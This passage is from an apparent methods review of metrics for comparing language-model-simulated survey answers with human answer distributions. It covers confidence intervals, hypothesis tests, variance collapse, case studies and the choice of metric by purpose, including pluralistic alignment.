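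The same idea works better with national surveys, because they have enough respondents to match any number of model runs. The usual method is to split the sample in half, but if each half has 1,300 people and the model has only 100 runs, the halves have much less sampling error than the model's results. Comparing 100 randomly drawn respondents with the rest shows what a perfect simulated sample of that size would score. In the running example, that score is a total variation of about 0.08, and a model that scores near it is as close to the human distribution as 100 runs can show.

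Distances between countries give a different kind of scale. They let readers compare a model's error with differences they already have some feeling for, but they don't show whether the error is small enough. If a simulated American sample is as far from real Americans as Germans are, it is not much use for predicting American answers. The distances also depend on the choice of questions. At the other end of the scale is the baseline of equal shares for every option. Moon and colleagues used the pooled human shares as a stricter baseline.

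### Confidence intervals and survey weights

The bootstrap estimates how much a score would change with a different sample of people. The researcher draws respondents from the survey at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recomputes the score. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval.

Czolgowski and Iyasele calculated intervals for the normalised Wasserstein distance for each of their 63 personas. The intervals were about 0.30 wide for personas with around 10 respondents and less than 0.05 wide for those with more than 300. The wider intervals could cover most of the differences between models and countries in their study. They therefore ranked personas by the lower end of the interval when choosing the five worst-simulated for each model, so that a small group couldn't make the list just because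 its respondents happened to be unusual.

They kept the model's 100 answers fixed because they considered them a given experimental quantity, not a sample. That is right for a question about those 100 answers, but for a question about the model, the researcher should resample both the model's answers and the human ones, since another 100 queries would give slightly different shares. For correlations, each draw must take a respondent's full set of answers, or a model's full session, because drawing the answers to each question separately would destroy the relationships between them.

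Bootstrap intervals don't correct the upward bias described above. Resampling adds more noise to the noise already in the sample, so when the two distributions match closely, the whole interval is too high. It will almost never include zero, even if the model's distribution matches the human one perfectly, so an interval above zero is not evidence of a real difference.

Resampling the difference between two models' scores is a better way to compare them than checking whether their separate intervals overlap, because both models answer the same hard questions. Kostikova and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of passages and scored both models on the same passages each time. GPT-5's lead over gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model, was not statistically significant in any setting. To generalise to other survey questions, a study has to resample the questions in the same way.

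Survey weights make the human sample less informative than its size suggests. Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, proposed a rough formula for the effective number of respondents, $1/\sum_h w_h^2$, where the weights $w_h$ add up to 1. In the earlier example of ten people, where two young respondents have weights of 0.2 and the other eight have 0.075, the formula gives 8. Formulas for sampling error should use this smaller number, and any comparison between two halves of a sample should use the same weights as the comparison with the model. Interviewing several people in the same neighbourhood lowers the effective number further, since neighbours tend to give similar answers.

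### Testing whether two distributions differ

Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, object to judging models by distances. They argue that the choice among KL, Wasserstein and other distances can be arbitrary, as can the threshold for calling a distance large. They propose instead to test the hypothesis that the human and model answers come from the same distribution.

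Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ again be the shares of people and of model answers on option $k$, now from $n_1$ people and $n_2$ model runs, and let $c_k$ be the option's share among all answers together. The test starts from a relative of the chi-square metric, which simplifies to

$$T = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\sum_k \frac{(p_k - q_k)^2}{c_k}$$

The researcher then mixes all the answers, randomly splits them into groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$, and recomputes $T$. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which $T$ exceeds its original value. If the p-value is below 0.05, the researcher rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal. As a check, Hong and colleagues also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which takes the largest of the boundary gaps that Wasserstein distance adds up.

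They applied both tests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model that is now outdated. They used 498 OpinionQA questions on which Americans disagree strongly, and prompted the model to answer as a member of a particular group, such as people from the Northeast. For every group, the first test rejected equality on at least 75% of the questions, whereas a perfect model would fail on about 5% by chance. Rejections were more common where human answers were more divided, rising from about 35% of the groups on the least divided questions to nearly all of them on the most divided.

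The finding that GPT-3.5-Turbo didn't reproduce these groups' answers is convincing. It is more doubtful that testing avoids arbitrary choices. For Model B in the running example, with 100 human and 100 model answers in exactly the listed shares, $T$ is 9.14. This gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the first test doesn't reject equality. The largest boundary gap is 0.20, just above the critical value of 0.192, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects equality. The result depends on whether the test uses the order of the options, which is the same choice that separates KL from Wasserstein distance.

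A bigger difficulty is that the test result depends on the number of answers. With 1,000 answers on each side and the same shares, Model B's $T$ is 91 and both tests strongly reject equality, although the model is no worse than before. With enough answers, even small errors become significant. Suppose a model matches the human distribution except that it moves 4% of all answers from "strongly disagree" to "agree strongly". Its human-first KL is 0.005 nats, far below the 0.07 between the United States and the United Kingdom, but with 2,000 answers on each side the p-value is about 0.03. Model B's KL is about twenty times as large, yet it passes the same test when the samples are small.

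A researcher can easily draw more model answers, which makes rejection more likely because no real model matches people exactly. The rejection rate is also a poor way to compare groups, because a group with more respondents will show more rejections at the same distance. Hong and colleagues note relatively high rates for people over 65, the widowed and the very religious, whom earlier work had found the least well represented. But every group's rate was high, so the test did little to separate them.

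A test is still useful for ruling out sampling noise as the explanation for a difference, but whether the difference matters depends on its size. Researchers can consider both by checking whether the whole confidence interval for a distance lies below an acceptable limit, such as the distance between two human samples they would treat as interchangeable. The limit is still a choice, as Hong and colleagues would point out, but readers can see the reason for it and dispute it.

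## When a model matches the average but not the spread

Some disagreements between metrics come from small samples or unclear formulas, but others would remain with unlimited data. The running example contains one of these. The earlier sections derived its scores, which ignore sampling error:

| | Exact copy of humans | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | A |
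| Standard deviation | 1.64 | 0.57 | 1.46 | B |
| Average-to-average MSD | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 | A |
| Answer-to-average MSD | 0.169 | 0.020 | 0.156 | A |
| Human-first KL (nats) | 0 | 1.61 | 0.10 | B |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | B |
| Wasserstein distance (steps) | 0 | 1.26 | 0.60 | B |

Model A does better on the metrics that use averages, and Model B does better on the three that compare whole answer distributions. Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the gap between averages, so A would also do better on that metric if B's average were more than 1.26 steps off, and possibly with a smaller error.

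Models like A are common. One reason is that researchers often judge simulated answers by how well they predict each person's answer, and the most accurate predictions vary less than people's actual answers do.

### Why accurate predictions vary too little

Suppose a model predicts the answer of each of $N$ people. Let $y_i$ be person $i$'s answer and $x_i$ the prediction for that person. As before, $m$ and $h$ are the averages of the predictions and the answers. Their standard deviations are $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_h$, and $r$ is the correlation between predictions and answers across people. Then

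$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2 = (m-h)^2 + (\sigma_m-\sigma_h)^2 + 2\sigma_m\sigma_h(1-r)$$

This follows because the mean square of any set of numbers is the square of their average plus their variance. The gaps $x_i - y_i$ have average $m-h$ and variance $\sigma_m^2+\sigma_h^2-2r\sigma_m\sigma_h$, and this variance rearranges into the last two terms.

The second term seems to reward a model for matching the human spread. But the third term grows with $\sigma_m$ whenever the correlation is below 1. The two terms together are smallest when

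$$\sigma_m = r\,\sigma_h$$

and the error is then $\sigma_h^2(1-r^2)$, if the averages match. A model whose predictions correlate with people's answers at 0.3 therefore gets its best score with 30% of the human standard deviation, or 9% of the human variance.

With the human variance of 2.70 from the running example and matching averages, the mean squared errors are:

| Correlation $r$ | Best spread ($r$ times the human one) | Human spread | Human average for everyone |
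|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.46 | 3.78 | 2.70 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 2.70 |

A model whose answers vary as much as people's needs a correlation above 0.5 with individual answers to have a lower squared error than a constant guess of the average, and simulated respondents rarely come close to that. In Ahn and colleagues' Megastudy, GPT-4.1's squared correlation with individual answers was 4.44%, a correlation of about 0.21. The standard deviation that minimizes squared error would then be about 0.21 times the human one, but GPT-4.1's was 0.63 times the human one on the median question. Its answers varied less than the participants' but more than was best for predicting them, which helps explain why guessing the average did slightly better.

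Even a perfect simulation would score badly on individual accuracy. Suppose that, for each person, a model drew an answer at random from the true distribution of answers among people with the same profile. The simulated sample would have the same spread as the human one. But the drawn answer and the real one would deviate independently from the average for that profile, so the mean squared error would be exactly twice what it would be if the model always predicted that average.

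In Suchecki and Florès's European data, the profiles explained 19.2% of the variance in human answers. A forecaster using those profiles would have an error of about 81% of the human variance, and guessing the overall average for everyone would give 100%. A perfect simulation would do worst on this measure, with an error of about 162%.

The formula can't fully explain variance collapse, because language models don't learn by minimising squared error on survey answers. Their initial training on text rewards accurate probabilities for the next token, and therefore the right spread. Further training as an assistant seems to reduce the spread, as Grief-Albert and colleagues' comparison of base and post-trained models suggested. The formula describes an additional pressure that appears when researchers choose models, prompts or settings by how well they predict individuals.

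### Conventional predictors lose spread too

If the prediction task itself favours low spread, statistical models other than language models should show it too. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Three open-weight language models used each respondent's demographic data and answers to 28 questions to predict their answers to 14 others. For comparison, the researchers trained two conventional predictors on other respondents: a logistic regression that used only demographic data, and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that also used the 28 answers.

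| Predictor | Exact matches | Standard deviation relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |

The random forest was the most accurate predictor, but its predictions varied less than those of two of the three language models. Ku and colleagues call the last column a variance ratio, but it is a ratio of standard deviations and must be squared to compare variances. The random forest's predictions therefore had only about 52% of the human variance.

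The same logic applies to the score used here, the share of exact matches. If 45% of people with a given profile choose option 2 and 40% choose option 3, a predictor gets the most matches by answering 2 for all of them. The logistic regression had the least information about each person, and its answers varied least. It hardly improved on giving everyone the most common answer, which matched 46.6% of the time.

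More widely spread answers aren't necessarily more realistic. One question asks people to place themselves between independence for Taiwan and unification with China, on a scale from 0 to 10. The standard deviation of the answers was 1.24 times the human one for gpt-oss, 1.12 times for Qwen and 0.69 times for the random forest. Yet the language models averaged 23.3% exact matches, compared with 56.1% for the random forest.

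The predictors had different information, which complicates the comparison. The random forest was trained on roughly 960 respondents who had answered the target questions, while the language models had no such examples. But the language models' prompts included the distribution of the population's answers, which may have helped them produce a realistic spread. Their ratios could be lower in studies that don't supply this information.

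### Purchases of instant noodles

Moon and colleagues give the clearest numerical example of averages and distributions leading to opposite conclusions, although their data are about purchases, not values. Their research group never released the survey data, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

The 52 respondents, all in their twenties, imagined shopping for a week's groceries under 12 conditions. Each condition offered one of four promotions, such as a coupon or a prize draw, on one of three noodle brands. Respondents then said whether they would buy noodles and, if so, which brand and how many packs.

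Ten language models answered on behalf of the same people. The prompts included each person's age, income, weekly noodle consumption and brand preferences. Each model answered five times for each person and condition, or 3,120 times per prompt format. The researchers compared these answers with three simple references: the human answers pooled across all conditions, a single point at the human average for each condition, and equal shares for every quantity.

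For the number of packs, these were some of the results:

| Source of quantities | Absolute gap in averages | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled human answers | 0.582 | 0.641 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.425 | 1.467 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.726 | 1.810 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.901 | 1.968 |
| Human average for everyone | 0 | 2.665 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2.631 | 2.977 |
| LLaVA-Next 8B | 2.945 | 3.155 |
| Equal shares | 4.481 | 4.623 |

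Predicting the human average for everyone gives no error in the average, but the Wasserstein distance between this prediction and people's purchases is more than four times that of the pooled answers. When every prediction is the same number, the distance equals the average absolute deviation from that number, so people's purchases differed from the average for their condition by an average of about 2.7 packs. The pooled answers don't account for the promotion and get the averages slightly wrong, but they preserve most of this variation.

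It is less clear that lost spread is the main problem for the language models. Moon and colleagues argue that the models respond to the promotions but their spread collapses, so scoring only the averages can mislead. But the pooled answers also beat every model on the averages. For seven of the ten models, the gap in averages is 88% to 97% of the Wasserstein distance, so most of that distance would remain even if the models had the right spread.

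A percentage this high doesn't show that the model's spread is right, either. In the running example, a model that always answers 1 has no spread, yet the gap in averages accounts for all of its Wasserstein distance of 2.0 steps.

Qwen3-VL-8B is the most convincing case of a model that matches people's average well but their distribution poorly. Of the ten models, it had the smallest gap between its average and people's, but only the fourth-smallest Wasserstein distance, which was about two and a half times as large as that gap.

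Some of the published figures are inconsistent. According to the paper's text, every model's distance falls between that of the pooled answers and that of the single point at the average, but GPT-4.1-nano and LLaVA-Next both have larger distances than the single point. For Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap in averages exceeds the Wasserstein distance, which is impossible if both figures come from the same answers. The discrepancy is large for Llama (2.098 compared with 1.669), so its second place on Wasserstein distance is doubtful.

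The pooled answers are also an unusually strong reference. As Moon and colleagues note, the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly, so a predictor had little to gain by accounting for them. The pool also contains the answers it is scored against, from the same 52 people. A fresh sample of 52 Koreans would probably have done worse, but the study didn't test one. Even so, Gemini's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.25 to 1.70, far above 0.641. That interval comes from resampling the 12 conditions, so it doesn't reflect uncertainty about the people.

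The other two outcomes show how much the result depends on the type of question. Whether someone buys is a yes/no question, so a model that matches the average must also match the spread. Four models predicted a purchase every time and were off by only about 5 percentage points, because nearly all the people bought something.

On the choice of brand, five of the ten models had a lower Jensen–Shannon divergence than the pooled human answers, which had 0.074. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the lowest, at 0.014. The promotions mattered more for this choice. Always predicting the most popular brand in each condition did much worse than the pooled answers, at 0.216.

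### A study of values in which averages dominate

If a researcher pairs predictions with people so that both rise together perfectly, $r$ is 1 and the third term of the paired formula disappears, leaving the squared gap in averages plus the squared gap in standard deviations. For two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions on a single scale, this sum equals $W_2^2$, the squared form of Wasserstein distance, which squares the length of every movement before averaging.

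Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, use the version for several dimensions to compare 106 language models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey:

$$W_2^2 = \lVert\mu_m-\mu_h\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_m+\Sigma_h-2\big(\Sigma_m^{1/2}\Sigma_h\Sigma_m^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

Here $\mu_m$ and $\mu_h$ list the model's and people's average scores on the ten values in Schwartz's theory, such as security and self-direction. The matrices $\Sigma_m$ and $\Sigma_h$ contain the variances of these scores and the covariances between them, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term is zero when the model's matrix equals the human one.

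The running example shows how the split works on one question. Model A has no gap in averages and a spread term of $(1.64-0.57)^2 \approx 1.16$. Model B has $0.6^2 = 0.36$ from the averages and only about 0.03 from the spread, so 92% of its squared distance comes from the averages. (The example's distributions aren't bell-shaped, so these figures only approximate the true squared distance.)

Zhang and colleagues found almost the same percentage in their data, with differences in averages accounting for about 91.9% of the squared distance between models and people. Most models were farther from their closest country than the two most distant national groups were from each other (0.484). Of the 21 models they counted, 11 had less total variance than the least varied national group.

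This looks like the opposite of the purchase study's conclusion, because the main error here is a shifted average rather than a collapse in spread. But the spread term is small only in comparison with very large gaps in averages. The models in the paper's main table have average scores roughly 0.9 from the global human average. If a gap of 0.9 makes up 91.9% of the squared distance, the rest corresponds to a distance of about 0.27, more than half the largest distance between national groups.

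It is also unclear how far the study's human and model variances can be compared. The human variance describes differences between respondents, while a model's variance describes how its value scores differ across 625 prompt backgrounds. The researchers wrote these backgrounds to vary economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy, each at five levels. The model answered 242 questions in each background, and the researchers averaged over its answer probabilities and combined the results into a single score for each of the ten values.

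A model that gave every answer option the same probability in all 625 backgrounds would vary a great deal in its individual answers, but its scores would be identical in every background, so their variance would be zero. A low variance in this study therefore means that a model's average answers barely change with the background. This is weak evidence of variance collapse in the sense usual in this literature. The finding that ten models varied more than the least varied nation is equally hard to interpret.

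The gap in averages also needs caution. The paper's formula for people averages item scores between 0 and 1, while its formula for models adds or subtracts item scores without dividing by the number of items. The code presumably puts both on the same scale, but any difference in scoring would appear as a shift in the averages. The researchers also used five language models to label the values each question measures. All five linked the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, which is odd because concern for people close to oneself belongs to benevolence in Schwartz's theory.

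The formula also treats both sets of scores as bell-shaped. This is more reasonable for scores averaged over many questions than for answers to a single question, because averaging tends to smooth out peaks. But Zhang and colleagues also sort the human respondents into five clusters, which a single bell shape doesn't describe well. When the scores aren't bell-shaped, the formula gives only a lower limit on the true distance.

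### Spread in business decisions

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) measures the two gaps separately. The study repeated nine published experiments in operations management with 11 language models. In these experiments, people mostly act as managers who order stock, set prices or forecast demand. The models often reproduced the original effects. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, replicated the findings of seven of the nine experiments. But the full distributions of the models' responses were often far from the human ones by Wasserstein distance.

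To explain the distance between the model and human distributions, the researchers calculated the absolute gap between their averages, $|m-h|$, and between their standard deviations, $|\sigma_m-\sigma_h|$. For LLaMA-70B, they attribute more than 70% of the distance to the difference in spread in four of the nine experiments. The difference in averages mattered more in two others, and the remaining three were mixed. In one ordering task, people's order quantities varied widely, while those of four strong models clustered around a few values.

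The 70% figure depends on how one defines a share, because ordinary Wasserstein distance doesn't divide into these two gaps. For Model B, the gap in averages is 100% of the distance and the gap in standard deviations is another 30%, for a total of 130%. The gaps themselves still have a clear meaning. For this one model, the larger error can be in either the average or the spread, depending on the task.

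Asking a model to reason first mostly changed its averages. In an inventory experiment, reasoning first raised LLaMA-70B's average order from 9.2 to 10.0 units under one payment scheme and from 7.9 to 9.5 under another, bringing both averages closer to the human ones. Improvements in spread were limited and appeared in only some experiments.

The models' written reasoning offers a possible explanation. Another language model rated these texts, and the gap in spread tended to be larger for simulated participants who justified repeating the same decision round after round. People kept adjusting to recent outcomes, even when that didn't help them. This is a correlation based on automated ratings, so it doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the rigid behaviour.

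Moon and colleagues suspect a similar effect in the noodle study. Averaged over all models and outcomes, Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.264 without reasoning, 0.286 with free reasoning and 0.290 with guided reasoning. They suggest that writing out a justification commits the model to it and narrows the answers. However, they didn't report the spread for each condition, and reasoning also made the models worse at matching how purchases differed between promotions. The differences in divergence are also fairly small. Changing the persona from plain text to a structured list had a larger effect, lowering the divergence from 0.283 to 0.237, although they call the effect of reasoning the largest.

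Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but it does so even on questions where people agree. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* tested this on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now outdated, by asking whether texts were offensive or abusive and sampling ten answers for each of 101 texts per dataset.

In the dataset where annotators disagreed most often, raising the temperature from nearly 0 to 2 lowered total variation from 0.26 to 0.22. In the dataset where they agreed fully on 86% of the texts, the same change raised it from 0.08 to 0.10. Ten answers per text leave a lot of sampling error, but the pattern is what one would expect when a single setting widens the spread of answers on every text.

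### What to report beside a distance

Three statistics show whether a distance comes from the average, the spread or both. The first is the gap in averages, $m-h$, whose sign shows the direction of the error. The second is the ratio of standard deviations, $\sigma_m/\sigma_h$. The third is the entropy gap, which is the entropy of the model's answers minus that of the human answers. A negative gap means the model's answers are more concentrated on a few options than the human answers are.

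| | Signed gap in averages | Ratio of standard deviations | Entropy gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.34 | −0.78 |
| Model B | +0.6 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

Some studies report spread as a ratio of standard deviations and others as a share of the human variance, which makes them harder to compare. In the Taiwanese study, the ratio of Qwen's standard deviation to the human one was 0.84, which means its variance was about 71% of the human variance. In the European data, GPT-5-mini's variance was 62% of the human variance, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.79. A reader who compared 0.84 directly with 62% might think the difference was much larger.

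An average ratio over many questions can also mislead. In the Taiwanese survey, gpt-oss averaged 0.85, but its ratio was 0.32 on whether a strong leader should be able to ignore parliament and elections, and 1.24 on Taiwan's independence. A model that varies far too little on half the questions and far too much on the rest could average 1. The median and range of the ratios, or a plot of all of them, would show this.

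On a bounded scale, an error in the average can limit the spread. If answers run from 0 to 1 and average $m$, their variance can't exceed $m(1-m)$. A model's average of 4.6 on the five-point jobs question becomes 0.9 when rescaled to that range, so its standard deviation is at most 0.3, or 1.2 points on the original scale. The ratio of that to the human standard deviation of 1.64 can't exceed 0.73. The low ratio may therefore be a consequence of the shifted average, and correcting the average may also restore some of the spread.

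The entropy gap doesn't depend on how the options are numbered, so researchers can use it for questions whose options have no order. But it ignores which options receive the answers. If 80% of people say yes and 80% of a model's answers are no, the entropy gap is zero and total variation is 0.60. The temperature study found such cases among its results and warns against using entropy alone. The study also averages the gap's absolute size over texts, which hides whether the model's answers varied too little or too much. Also reporting the average of the signed gaps would show which error outweighs the other.

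### Equal variance with a different shape

A model can match both the average and the variance and still miss how divided people are. Consider two new distributions on the five-point scale:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Model | 0.125 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.74 |

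The people split into two equal groups, with nobody in the middle. Three quarters of the model's answers are at the midpoint, and a few are at each extreme. The two distributions have identical means and standard deviations and nearly identical entropies, so all three diagnostics would suggest an excellent match. The Gaussian formula gives a distance of zero.

Yet the two distributions have no option in common. Total variation is 1, its maximum, and answers have to move one full step on average to make the distributions match. The variance can't distinguish them because it adds up squared distances from the mean. One answer two steps away counts as much as four answers one step away, so a few extreme answers can offset a large group in the middle.

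The shares of answers at the midpoint and at the two ends of the scale show the difference. In this example, none of the people choose the midpoint or either end, while 75% of the model's answers are at the midpoint and 25% are at the ends. In the running example, 60% of the human answers are at the ends, compared with 4% of Model A's and 55% of Model B's. On longer scales, answers can form two clusters anywhere on the scale, so a plot of the full distributions is safer than any fixed set of shares.

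## Matching the metric to the purpose

Hong and colleagues point out that it is hard to choose between KL divergence and Wasserstein distance without first stating which properties the distance should have. Those properties depend on the purpose of the study, because an error that ruins one use of a model can be harmless in another. A researcher can write down which error would lead to a wrong decision, then choose a metric that increases as that error grows.

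### Estimating an average

Suppose a ministry wants to track the average answer to the jobs question. The mistake that matters most is an average that is too high or too low, so the primary metric is the signed gap in averages for one question, or average-to-average MSD for many.

A small poll makes a good human reference value here. The average answer of $n$ randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of $\sigma_h^2/n$, so a model whose average is off by $m-h$ does as well as a poll of

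$$n = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{(m-h)^2}$$

people. For Model B this is $2.70/0.36 = 7.5$, so the ministry would do slightly better by asking eight people at random. Mistral's best MSD against Americans, 0.022, looked small next to the differences between countries. But if American answers typically have a variance of 0.08 on the 0–1 scale (a standard deviation of about two and a half steps on a ten-point scale), a poll of four people would do about as well.

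Even for this purpose, averages can mislead because they can match by chance. Model A's average is right only because its errors on the two sides of the scale cancel. They may not cancel on the next question, so Wasserstein distance is a useful second metric. If another plausible spacing of the options changes the ranking of models, the ministry should track the share of people who agree instead.

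The choice also changes when the researcher can survey some real people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, recommend statistical calibration for research that has to confirm a hypothesis. This method combines a human sample with a larger set of model predictions. In a simple version, $y_i$ is the answer of surveyed person $i$, $x_i$ is the model's prediction for that person, and the model also predicts answers for $N$ people whom nobody surveyed:

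$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\lambda x_i) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j$$

If the model's predictions are all half a step too high, the error enters both sums with opposite signs and cancels, assuming that the surveyed people are a random sample of the population. With a very large $N$ and the best choice of $\lambda$, the variance of the estimate is $\sigma_h^2(1-r^2)/n$, where $r$ is the correlation between predictions and individual answers. The model's usefulness therefore depends only on $r^2$, and the gap in averages no longer matters.

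For GPT-4.1 in the Megastudy, $r^2$ was 4.44%, so 1,000 people plus unlimited predictions are about as informative as 1,046 people alone. Setting $\lambda = 1$, which gives the predictions full weight, would produce an estimate with roughly 13% more variance than one from the human sample alone. Hullman and colleagues warn that the gains may be modest because human behaviour varies so much.

### Representing minority and opposed views

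A city that uses a model to anticipate objections to a plan can tolerate an average that is slightly off, but not a model that almost never produces an objection many residents hold.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example in which 70%, 20% and 10% of people choose three answers, and a model gives them shares of 70%, 30% and 0%. Total variation is only 0.10, although the model never gives the answer that 10% of people choose. Another model with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% also scores 0.10 but still gives all three answers. Human-first KL divergence distinguishes the two models, since it is infinite for the first and 0.027 nats for the second.

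Human-first KL is therefore the natural primary metric for this purpose. It ignores the order of the answer options, so questions with ordered options should also use Wasserstein distance to show whether strong opposition has turned into mild opposition or into support. The human reference value is the KL score between a random sample of respondents, equal in number to the model's answers, and the remaining respondents, with the same smoothing.

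If changing the smoothing constant changes the ranking of models, KL depends on that constant as much as on the models. It is then safer to report total variation, along with a list of the answers that at least 5% of people chose but the model gave less than a tenth as often as people did. The 5% threshold is arbitrary, but the list lets readers see which views the model underrepresents.

None of these scores shows who holds a view. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose option A, and the model reverses these percentages. Total variation is 0 for the whole population but 0.60 within each group. If the city wants to know which residents will object, it has to compute the metric within each group, and the estimates for small groups will have wide confidence intervals.

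### Simulating respondents

Researchers who replace part of a sample with simulated people usually plan to study how answers to different questions relate, so the simulated people need realistic combinations of answers. Single-question metrics don't measure these combinations. When Kumagae and Kaneko compared only sources whose answer shares matched the human ones, the average Jensen–Shannon distance per question stayed between 0.08 and 0.11, while the respondent coverage gap ranged from 1.04 to 1.16. The coverage gap is a sensible primary metric here, and the gap for an equally large sample of other real people can serve as the human reference value.

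The coverage gap is calculated on a whole sample, so it doesn't reflect which demographic traits belong to which respondent. A second metric should therefore compare how much of the variation in answers a trait explains among people and among simulated respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) made this comparison for four models, using ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

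Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a team uses the simulation to decide which demographic segment to target. The models made gaps between segments two to four times too large and identified the wrong segment in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. Larger models were no better at this.

When a study needs to simulate particular people, the primary metric is accuracy on individual answers. People don't always give the same answers twice, so this accuracy should be compared with how consistently they answer on a retest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues in which simulations based on long interviews reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

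Such a figure also needs a simple baseline. Suppose people repeat 80% of their answers and a simulation matches 68%, which gives the same 85%. If looking up the most common answer among people with the same traits matches 60%, the lookup scores 75%. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the models at best tied with such a lookup on the American questions and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate on the international ones. The lookup used real answers to the same questions, so it can't replace a model on a question nobody has asked yet. But it shows that the models added little where human data existed.

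A researcher who only wants to know whether an experiment will have an effect may need none of these metrics. Zhang and colleagues, who repeated experiments in operations management, consider models suitable for trying out theories because the models often reproduce the direction and significance of effects. They advise caution when a simulation will guide the design of a real system, because the system's performance depends on the whole distribution of behaviour. For example, a few very large orders can leave a warehouse out of stock even if the simulated average order size is accurate.

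Counting reproduced effects doesn't show how often models produce effects that don't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues' study of 156 experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. When an effect was not significant among people, models produced a significant result in up to 83% of cases, depending on the model. The false-positive rate is therefore the second metric for this purpose. Hullman and colleagues accept informal checks of this kind for exploring ideas but want calibration with human data before anyone treats a simulated result as confirmed.

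### Judging a deployed assistant

People rarely ask an assistant to pick a number from 1 to 5. Libovický acknowledges that a model may advocate certain values when asked about them directly but write other texts that reflect different ones, and knows of no method that solves this problem.

The primary metric should use the models' replies to realistic requests. Human judges can sort the replies by the position each one takes, and total variation can measure the difference between the resulting shares and the shares the developer wants. The reference value is the total variation between the shares two judges produce when they sort the same replies. If survey answers and realistic replies rank the models differently, the developer should use the ranking from the realistic replies.

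The same outputs can come from different values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether models follow an organisation's own decision policy or merely reach similar decisions. In one domain, models with very different scores for following the policy had similar decision accuracy. A useful second metric therefore measures whether decisions change as the policy requires when only one consideration, such as cost or fairness, is varied.

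This leaves open which shares a developer should aim for. In the previous cases, human answers were the target because the output was supposed to describe people, but an assistant that gives advice has no such obvious target.

### Distributional, steerable and Overton pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can respond to human disagreement. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. A steerably pluralistic model takes on a particular perspective when asked and represents it faithfully. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all reasonable answers in one reply. (The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.)

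Under distributional pluralism, the metrics that compare answer shares apply directly. Model B is better on the jobs question, and a model that always gives the same answer fails, no matter how sensible that answer is.

A good score for steerable pluralism requires more than a change in the answers. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring how much closer the instruction brings the model to the group $g$ that it names:

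$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_g, P_H^g)$$

Here $P_0$ is the model's default distribution, $P_g$ its distribution after the instruction, $P_H^g$ the group's own distribution and $D$ any suitable distance. In the example from Durmus and colleagues, telling the model to answer as someone from Russia raised "morally unacceptable" from 0.8% to 73.9%, while about 31% of Russians chose it. This large change moved the model farther from the Russians' answers. With all other answers grouped together, the total variation distance rose from 0.30 to 0.43, so $\Delta_g$ is about −0.13.

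Overton pluralism needs different metrics, because the shares of a model's answers don't measure how many views one reply contains. Wu and Bodhwani propose two. Coverage is the proportion of the views people support that appear in the reply, and validity is the proportion of views in the reply that people support. If people support four views and a reply presents five, including three of those four, coverage is 75% and validity is 60%. Listing more views can raise coverage, but adding views nobody holds lowers validity. Both metrics depend on how finely the researcher divides the views and on who decides which ones are reasonable.

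These metrics are much less established than the survey metrics. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they evaluate, placing some under more than one kind. Only four of the 38 resulting entries concerned Overton pluralism, compared with 18 for distributional and 16 for steerable pluralism.

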